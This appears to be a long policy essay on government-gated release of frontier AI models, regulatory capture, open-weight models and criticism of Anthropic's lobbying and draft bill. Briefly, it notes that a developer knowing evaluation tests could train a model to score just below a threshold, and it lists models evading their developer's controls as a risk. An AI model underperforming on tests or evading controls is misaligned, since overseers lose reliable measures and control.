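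Secrecy makes sense for some of this material. If a developer knew the exact hacking tests, it could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign spies could use a list of early users to choose targets. It is much harder to see how an enemy could use a description of the government's legal authority, the general criteria for choosing partners, or the steps a company can take if it disagrees.

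### Is this licensing in practice?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner asks which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner gives the argument in more detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

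Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing and bases the argument on the sequence of events. The government said it would not require permission, then forced one company's models off the market. Two weeks later, a second company limited its release when officials asked, and waited for their approval before selling more widely. Every developer now knows what might happen if it refuses. Conner concludes that the president in effect sets the standards, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model, all without authority from Congress.

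This conclusion has support on both the left and the right. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the executive order had set up involuntary pre-approval from the start.

Conner's main worry is favouritism. In Conner's hypothetical examples, a president could secretly count the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner proposes letting the government restrict a model temporarily, but with disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to override the decision.

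Supporters of the framework can point out that the industry itself began giving selected customers early access to new models. The America First Policy Institute describes the executive order as a response to programmes such as OpenAI's, which give trusted defenders new models before the public, and says the order standardises these programmes. But if the government picks the early customers, every company may have to follow the same choice, whereas a company that picks its own can change its mind at any time and its rivals can choose differently.

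Some critics think the government has done too little. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the executive order created a sound structure but should have made it mandatory. An essay in Tech Policy Press also accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to leaving the process to the White House's discretion. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. Khan said the result was an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, as quoted by PYMNTS.

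"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of June and July, because two companies could not sell their best models widely until officials agreed. Whether it also describes the period since August depends on what happens to a company that declines a review or releases a model against officials' wishes. Only someone who has read the framework could know whether it covers those cases.

### Why open-weight models limit what a gate can do

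A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did within hours. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because copies are on other people's machines. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of their weights, but only if applied at the right points. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government with few ways to regulate open-weight models. According to Protect Democracy, the pre-release framework applies only to closed models.

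How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap was about three months on average, and the May 2026 estimate that Chan and colleagues cite is about four months. An average across many skills may not hold for hacking. One mid-2026 estimate, in a news article that Currier reposted, was that China would have a model comparable to Mythos in at most six to twelve months. These comparisons use announced models, so they understate the gap if a company is using a stronger one internally.

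The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka shows Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leading the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Much of hacking is probably ordinary skill with software, which no developer wants to remove. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material.

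The United States and China disagree about how Chinese developers keep up with US ones. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official called it the main reason the gap between the two countries is narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies considered it one of several causes.

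The answer affects how well gates work. Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model, and a rival cannot get them from a model that only fifty vetted partners can use. If the US official is right, keeping a model from the public would delay imitators as well as misusers, but if Chinese developers make most of their progress themselves, it would hardly slow them. Even if the official is right, a public version such as Fable gives rivals plenty of answers about programming, and the Kimi test suggests that programming skill helps a lot with hacking.

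### How long a head start is worth

Defenders benefit from a gate between the day they get a model and the day attackers can use an equally strong one. Call this head start H, in months. If half of the remaining flaws get repaired every h months, the share that defenders have fixed by the end is

1 − 2^(−H/h)

The values of h below are illustrative. One month might suit a browser that updates itself, and twelve months the equipment in a hospital.

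| Head start | Half fixed in 1 month | Half fixed in 3 months | Half fixed in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 50% | 16% |
| 7 months | 99% | 80% | 33% |
| 12 months | Over 99% | 94% | 50% |

Glasswing partners got access to Mythos Preview on April 7, almost seven months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The middle row applies if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview at hacking. If no open-weight model has matched it yet, the partners still have a head start.

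VulnCheck's count suggests that many repairs are slower than any column in the table. If the average flaw in Anthropic's ledger had been waiting two months when VulnCheck counted, the 4% repair rate implies that fixing half the flaws would take roughly 32 months. A seven-month head start would then be enough to fix only about 14%. The two months are a guess, and maintainers probably deal with the worst flaws first. Still, helping maintainers repair flaws faster may protect more people than extending the gate, because doubling the speed of repair has the same effect in the formula as doubling the head start and doesn't require keeping anyone out.

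The formula also implies that limits on access to a closed model should expire. Once attackers can download an equally strong model, the limits mostly affect people who obey the rules. If the company has built a stronger model in the meantime, it has a reason to limit access to that one.

### What defenders gained and others lost

The best argument for starting with large companies is that their customers benefit without having access to Mythos themselves. The organisations with access gained months of work with tools that attackers did not have, and some of them maintain software that almost everyone uses. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the repaired software benefits.

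Everyone else depends on those companies to look for the right flaws. A small firm that secures software for dental clinics knows that software's weak points better than Apple does, but it was not among the partners in April. Anthropic has since widened access. By the autumn, any security team could apply to use its models' more advanced hacking abilities, and Anthropic gives trusted teams the tools it built for Glasswing if they ask. Applicants still need Anthropic's approval, and Tech Policy Press notes that the criteria for selecting organisations under the government's limits remain unpublished.

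Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration also largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework for companies, and that groups on both left and right want the text published. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen, though whether such rules protect the leading companies from competition is a larger question.

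When access is restricted, researchers lose the chance to check companies' claims. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if companies were building harmful capabilities that governments then used, "we wouldn't know". Academic cryptographers have similar complaints about blocked requests. Anthropic lets outsiders test Fable's safeguards and considers their reports, but these tests tell outsiders little about the underlying model.

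Other countries have the least control over access. The June order cut off foreign customers without warning, and Americans got Mythos 5 back first. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Another firm, HSF Kramer (2026), noted that the government had not published the standards for its reviews, so foreign businesses cannot predict when they will get a new model.

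Governments abroad had already started preparing for Mythos-like models in the spring. The newsletter techieray lists a joint statement by the Bank of England, Britain's financial regulator and the Treasury, a task force for Japan's financial sector, and a security committee in South Korea. The European Commission supported releasing Mythos in stages. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI companies set the standards for access case by case, and that the question of who may use the models is moving from open politics into national security.

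Foreign customers can turn to Chinese models instead. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned in June that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A bank in Frankfurt that had built its software on Fable lost access to the model overnight. If the bank had downloaded Kimi, a Chinese model, it would have had a weaker model, but no government could have switched it off.

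## Do these restrictions concentrate power in the leading companies?

Some of these restrictions do concentrate power in the leading companies. Controls that apply only when a company releases a model leave the strongest AI with its maker, and costly rules can keep out challengers even if nobody intends it. Limits on what companies may do with their own models would constrain the leaders more than their challengers, and an unrestrained race could concentrate power more than most of the proposed rules would. Critics usually combine four claims: the leaders' motive is commercial, the rules would raise rivals' costs, restricted access keeps the best models with their makers, and whoever administers a slowdown could favour one company.

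### How regulatory capture works

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by burdening their rivals. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established firm but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the firms lobby for it and the customers hardly notice. Regulators also rely on the industry for information, and many of them later take jobs there. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between US states, admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and 1978, although dozens of companies applied.

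Capture can happen without bad intentions. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, pointed out that bans on selling alcohol on Sundays benefited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally while the shops were closed. An AI company can be in both positions at once, because it can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from a rule against it.

Many safety rules cost every company they cover about the same, because auditing a model takes similar work whether its developer is rich or poor. If a rule costs F a year, the burden on a developer with an annual budget of B is F / B. In the illustrative table, F is $20 million.

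| Developer | Annual budget | Rule applies to everyone | Budgets below $500 million exempt | Exemption, with audit costs shared by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $50 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Challenger | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Leader | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Applying the rule to every company would probably close the startup, and exempting the startup prevents that. But the challenger still pays a share 33 times as large as the leader's, and it is more likely than the startup to take the leader's customers. The exemption also gives a company with a budget of $490 million a reason not to grow. In the last column, the two larger companies pay the same percentage into a fund that covers both audits, which removes the leader's advantage.

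A burden of 3.3% is unlikely to drive anyone out of business, but a delay could. If the challenger has to wait three months for an evaluator before it can sell its first product, it spends about $150 million in that time with no sales. The leader has to wait too, but its older products keep earning money.

US toy safety rules show how regulation can favor large companies and how lawmakers can partly correct this. After Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, some coated in lead paint, Congress required laboratory tests for children's products. Mattel got permission to use its own laboratories, while small toymakers had to pay outside ones. Congress eased the rules for small manufacturers in 2011.

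### Would AI rules raise rivals' costs?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied in a statement that month that Anthropic had supported the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and had proposed an early version of that exemption.

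The exemption addresses the concern for startups, but it doesn't help a company just above the threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law therefore cost the leaders little, while a newcomer might have to build those practices from scratch. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, considered this fair. According to a California State Senate press release, turning voluntary commitments into law creates a "level playing field" because it also binds companies that might otherwise skip them. Publishing a safety plan is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so SB 53 probably keeps out very few companies. Compulsory audits and approval before release would cost more.

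Open-source advocates also worry that developers of open-weight models could not follow some rules, however much they spent. Developers can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or monitor what those people do with it, so a law that required either would in effect ban open weights. In the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla published in October 2023, Yann LeCun and many other signatories warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for espionage, LeCun accused people seeking regulatory capture of spreading fear "so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

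The 2026 proposals mostly don't go that far, since they cover only the strongest models. But the best open-weight models catch up with today's frontier within months, and a fixed capability threshold would then apply to them. Their developers couldn't meet a duty to monitor users or recall a model. The safety argument for such a duty is also strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can undo the release if a model turns out to be dangerous.

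### Is the motive commercial?

Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The company was then telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf calls Amodei's September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way.

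Fortune (2026) reports a similar complaint from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September and who has experience of both Anthropic and OpenAI. He said the two leading companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

One way to test a company's motives is to check whether it supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals. SB 53 is not such a rule, and neither are limits on selling chips to China, which handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November comes closer, because it would most burden a company with a strong new model and a highly automated research team. This proposal, published ten weeks after Karpf wrote, is evidence against the claim that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. However, the only wait Anthropic has accepted is 14 days, which is a small burden.

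Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent, whatever anyone's motives. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators sit beside its staff, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If the company's backers pay them equally well, they are no longer independent. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

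METR has shown some independence by publishing findings awkward for Anthropic, but Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's assessors, which is the kind of temptation Karpf has in mind. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who writes that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Amodei's proposal to require evaluators by law would partly solve this problem.

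Lawmakers don't need to know a chief executive's private motives, which nobody can prove. The motives behind a proposed rule don't determine whether it is good or whether it entrenches the executive's company.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an unusual coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories write that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to resist what they see as a reckless bid for power, justified as serving the greater good. (The Future of Life Institute quotes a different ending, about curbing Anthropic's political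 influence, which is not in the published text.)

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, names the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as the organiser. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center says only that it "joined" the coalition, but both contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, reported about 430 signatures by the evening of November 19.

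The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the heads of PauseAI, which wants to stop it. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Joseph Jacks, who invests in open-source companies, signed alongside Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who wants superintelligence banned. They also include the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says the members disagree on almost everything but all see the danger of a company that convinces itself its dominance serves the greater good.

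Several signatories run AI businesses, but the breadth of the coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is not limited to its competitors or to one side of the AI debate. That breadth also explains why the signatories ask for no particular rule, since Verdon and PauseAI would be unlikely to agree on one.

They single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". It is fair to judge a company by its own claims, but this doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, and the agents that attacked Wolf's company in July were OpenAI's.

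### The charges and the record

The signatories are largely right that pledges have been weakened. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this unilateral commitment with promises of regular risk reports and a safety roadmap. The new version also separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic announced the change and major news outlets covered it within a day, so the signatories' word "quietly" does not fit it.

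People close to the policy explain the change differently from its critics. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped promote such policies from the start, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal and that the hope was for voluntary practices to become a minimum standard for later regulation. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business".

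The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. State law offers little protection against this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's safety plan and lets the company drop a commitment by publishing a new version.

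Anthropic's listing prospectus supports the charge that it is racing towards self-improvement, though not necessarily the charge of deception. The company told investors how much of its code Claude writes, which fits Max Tegmark's complaint that it advertises self-improvement as a strength. But Anthropic also warned of existential risks in the prospectus, and securities law requires companies to disclose important risks as well as strengths. The contradiction is more between Anthropic's fears and its actions than between its public and private statements.

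In a 2023 investor presentation obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic described plans for an "algorithm for AI self-teaching". The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction has not come true so far, since the leading companies are still rarely more than a few months apart. But the presentation shows that Anthropic's plans for growth included the kind of permanent lead that its critics fear.

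The lobbying charge goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans for very expensive models. That July, Anthropic asked for major changes, including removing a new state agency for frontier models and stopping the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Lawmakers made many of the changes in August. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Life Institute is right that Anthropic withheld its support until lawmakers had removed important provisions, but it leaves out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed even the weaker bill.

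Critics accuse Anthropic of two opposite kinds of regulatory capture. Sacks thinks the company wants rules strict enough to hurt startups, while the MisAnthropic coalition thinks it wants rules too weak to constrain itself. Both could be right about different rules, but the 2024 episode fits only the coalition's accusation.

### The leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its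 developer's controls. Automated AI research, one of the four risks in Amodei's June proposal, is not on this list.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, which is the problem Karpf described. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, adds that only a federal judge could halt a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

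Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that the draft might make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release, and might prevent stronger laws from passing later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He does not consider it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

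Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the company's June framework into legal language because policymakers had asked what that would look like. He said it left out some things the company wanted in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to draft. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate. He argues that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would accept, and that Anthropic was still offering weak terms in September, when its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown.

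*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic as on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft. Amodei's November proposals went further than the draft in several respects. They would let the government block training as well as release, and would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Public criticism probably had some influence on these changes, though Amodei may have planned them anyway.

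### How Anthropic answers its critics

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the MisAnthropic Statement directly. In September, a spokesperson responding to Coxon's resignation said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Amodei gave a much fuller answer in October to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who had listed nine complaints about Anthropic. They ranged from $500 billion in computing deals to the leaked draft bill. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the deals and the automation of research ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He admitted that Anthropic could have better handled the bill and a remark that "you can't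 do safety from second place". He also welcomed the scrutiny, writing that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

His own list was of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including backing SB 53, applying strict filters on biology, holding back Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and recently giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic bore these losses, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of the decisions. The list is evidence that the company's concern for safety isn't only marketing, but it doesn't show that the company should have the power it is accumulating.

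Amodei's main defence is what he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that if a leading company adopts a good practice, it can attract employees and customers who care about that practice, and rivals then copy it. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

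There is some evidence that AI companies follow a leading rival's safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework within a year of Anthropic's first one, and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators on the same day Amodei did. But rivals can also lower each other's standards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment partly because competitors had not made similar ones.

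Nate Soares, a MisAnthropic signatory who writes online as So8res, objects to the defence on moral grounds. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does has an even greater responsibility to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". By that standard, Amodei's call for legislation is progress, but a draft bill with a very high threshold for government action was a setback.

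### Does gated access keep the best models with their makers?

The claim that these restrictions concentrate power in the leading companies has the most direct evidence. Anthropic has paused the general release of new models, but its staff can still use them. Anthropic and OpenAI also use their models to build successors, but forbid customers from using them to build competitors.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of research every six months, and outsiders can buy a model only three months after its maker starts using it. Outside researchers would then work at about 71% of the maker's speed, even with equal talent and computing power. If the speed doubled every two months, the same three-month delay would reduce them to about 35%. Gated access that does little harm to competition today could therefore do a lot of harm once research is highly automated.

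In January 2026, Amodei acknowledged that after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He noted that they control large data centres, know best how to use frontier models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He concluded that "the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny". Restricting access to a model makes that scrutiny harder because outsiders can't examine it.

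For now, several rival companies have frontier models, and open-weight models follow within months. Power is therefore held by a small group of companies rather than a single one. Releasing every model at once, as the critics propose, would give attackers the same tools as defenders.

### Could the administrator favour one company?

Chan and colleagues warned that a government could use a slowdown to hold back every company except one it preferred. Events in 2026 suggest this danger is real, though Anthropic, the leading advocate of regulation, did not benefit from them. In February, the US Department of War moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. In June, the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market. These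 decisions show how much officials can already do to a single company, though they don't prove favouritism.

The leaked bill's high threshold and its requirement that a judge decide would make it harder for a president to block a model for political reasons. They would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model, because nobody may be able to show an imminent risk to 50 people until it is too late. A law could instead let an agency block a model immediately but require it to convince a court within a few weeks.

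Companies could also favour themselves if they administered a slowdown jointly. They would decide which models count as frontier models, and could set safety tests that suited their own methods. More technical rules would make this favouritism harder for officials to notice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, finding that the blueprint's most important requirements, including outside audits and severe-risk evaluations, depend on methods that do not exist yet. Whoever develops those methods will have great influence over the law, and AI companies employ many of the people best able to develop them.

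### Would an unrestrained race be worse?

Chan and colleagues also argue that an intelligence explosion could destroy existing checks on power. If so, the leading company could become more entrenched without rules than with them. In the illustrative example below, a leader starts six months ahead of its rival. The figures show each company's position a year later, measured in months of progress at today's pace from the rival's current model.

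| What happens | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, steady progress | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| No limit, and better AI speeds up research | 37 | 21 | 16 |
| Both at half speed | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Both at half speed, but the rival first waits 3 months for approval | 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Only the leader at half speed | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Both at full speed up to a common ceiling of 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

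In the second row, every six months of progress add half of today's pace, so the leader starts out 1.5 times as fast as its rival. The gap nearly triples, and no rule in the table changes it nearly as much. Slowing both equally doesn't change the gap. Only a common ceiling or a limit on the leader alone closes it.

The argument depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. If progress stays steady, the slow approval process in the fourth row entrenches the leader more than having no rule would. The example also assumes that rivals learn nothing from the leader, although companies hire each other's staff, study each other's products and train models on each other's answers. Supporters can reasonably claim that some limits guard against the worst kind of concentration, but not that all limits do.

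### Rules that would entrench the leaders less

Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, suggest basing the strictest duties on what a company's AI can do. This protects challengers better than a budget threshold, because a company well behind the frontier would be exempt however much it spent. It would also cover a small company that built something dangerous. A challenger would still have to meet the rules once it caught up, so dividing audit costs in proportion to companies' budgets would help.

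Several groups want someone other than the companies to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants mandatory outside audits, and in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require them. According to another California State Senate press release, Wiener and fellow legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading companies not to wait for governments and to make their own agreement, with third parties verifying it. Such an agreement could come sooner than a law, but without an independent administrator it could become the cartel that Sacks fears.

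It also matters who chooses and pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. But METR's experience suggests that few people have the skills, so random assignment would have a small pool to draw on.

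Giving outsiders access would weaken the criticism of gated models. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society groups to get timely access to AI that can detect, document and contest unlawful or harmful uses of AI. For example, a group suing over a government's automated benefit decisions might need a model as strong as the one that made them. An independent panel could decide which academics get access to dangerous capabilities and hear appeals, so that a company could not exclude researchers for criticising it.

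Limits that apply to internal use as well as release address the same problem more directly. Amodei's waiting period would do this, and so would Patel's proposal to make companies release a model before using it to build the next one. Patel's proposal would reduce insiders' advantage more, but it would also increase the risk of misuse. Under Amodei's, the company would still have the best model but for a time could not use it to extend its lead.

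Expiry dates would make governments justify their restrictions again. Conner wants limits on individual models to be temporary, and the Defense Production Act's antitrust exemption lapses after five years unless the government renews it. But lawmakers often renew such powers out of habit. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, but renewals kept some in force until 2020. Requiring governments to publish evidence that a restriction is still needed would make automatic renewal harder.

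Public computing resources would help people who can't afford to compete with the leading companies. California's SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though lawmakers still have to fund it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allocate computing power to safety research and beneficial uses such as finding treatments for neglected diseases. A public cluster with a hundredth of a leading company's chips could not train a rival frontier model, but it could run strong open-weight models for universities and let independent researchers repeat some of the companies' safety experiments.
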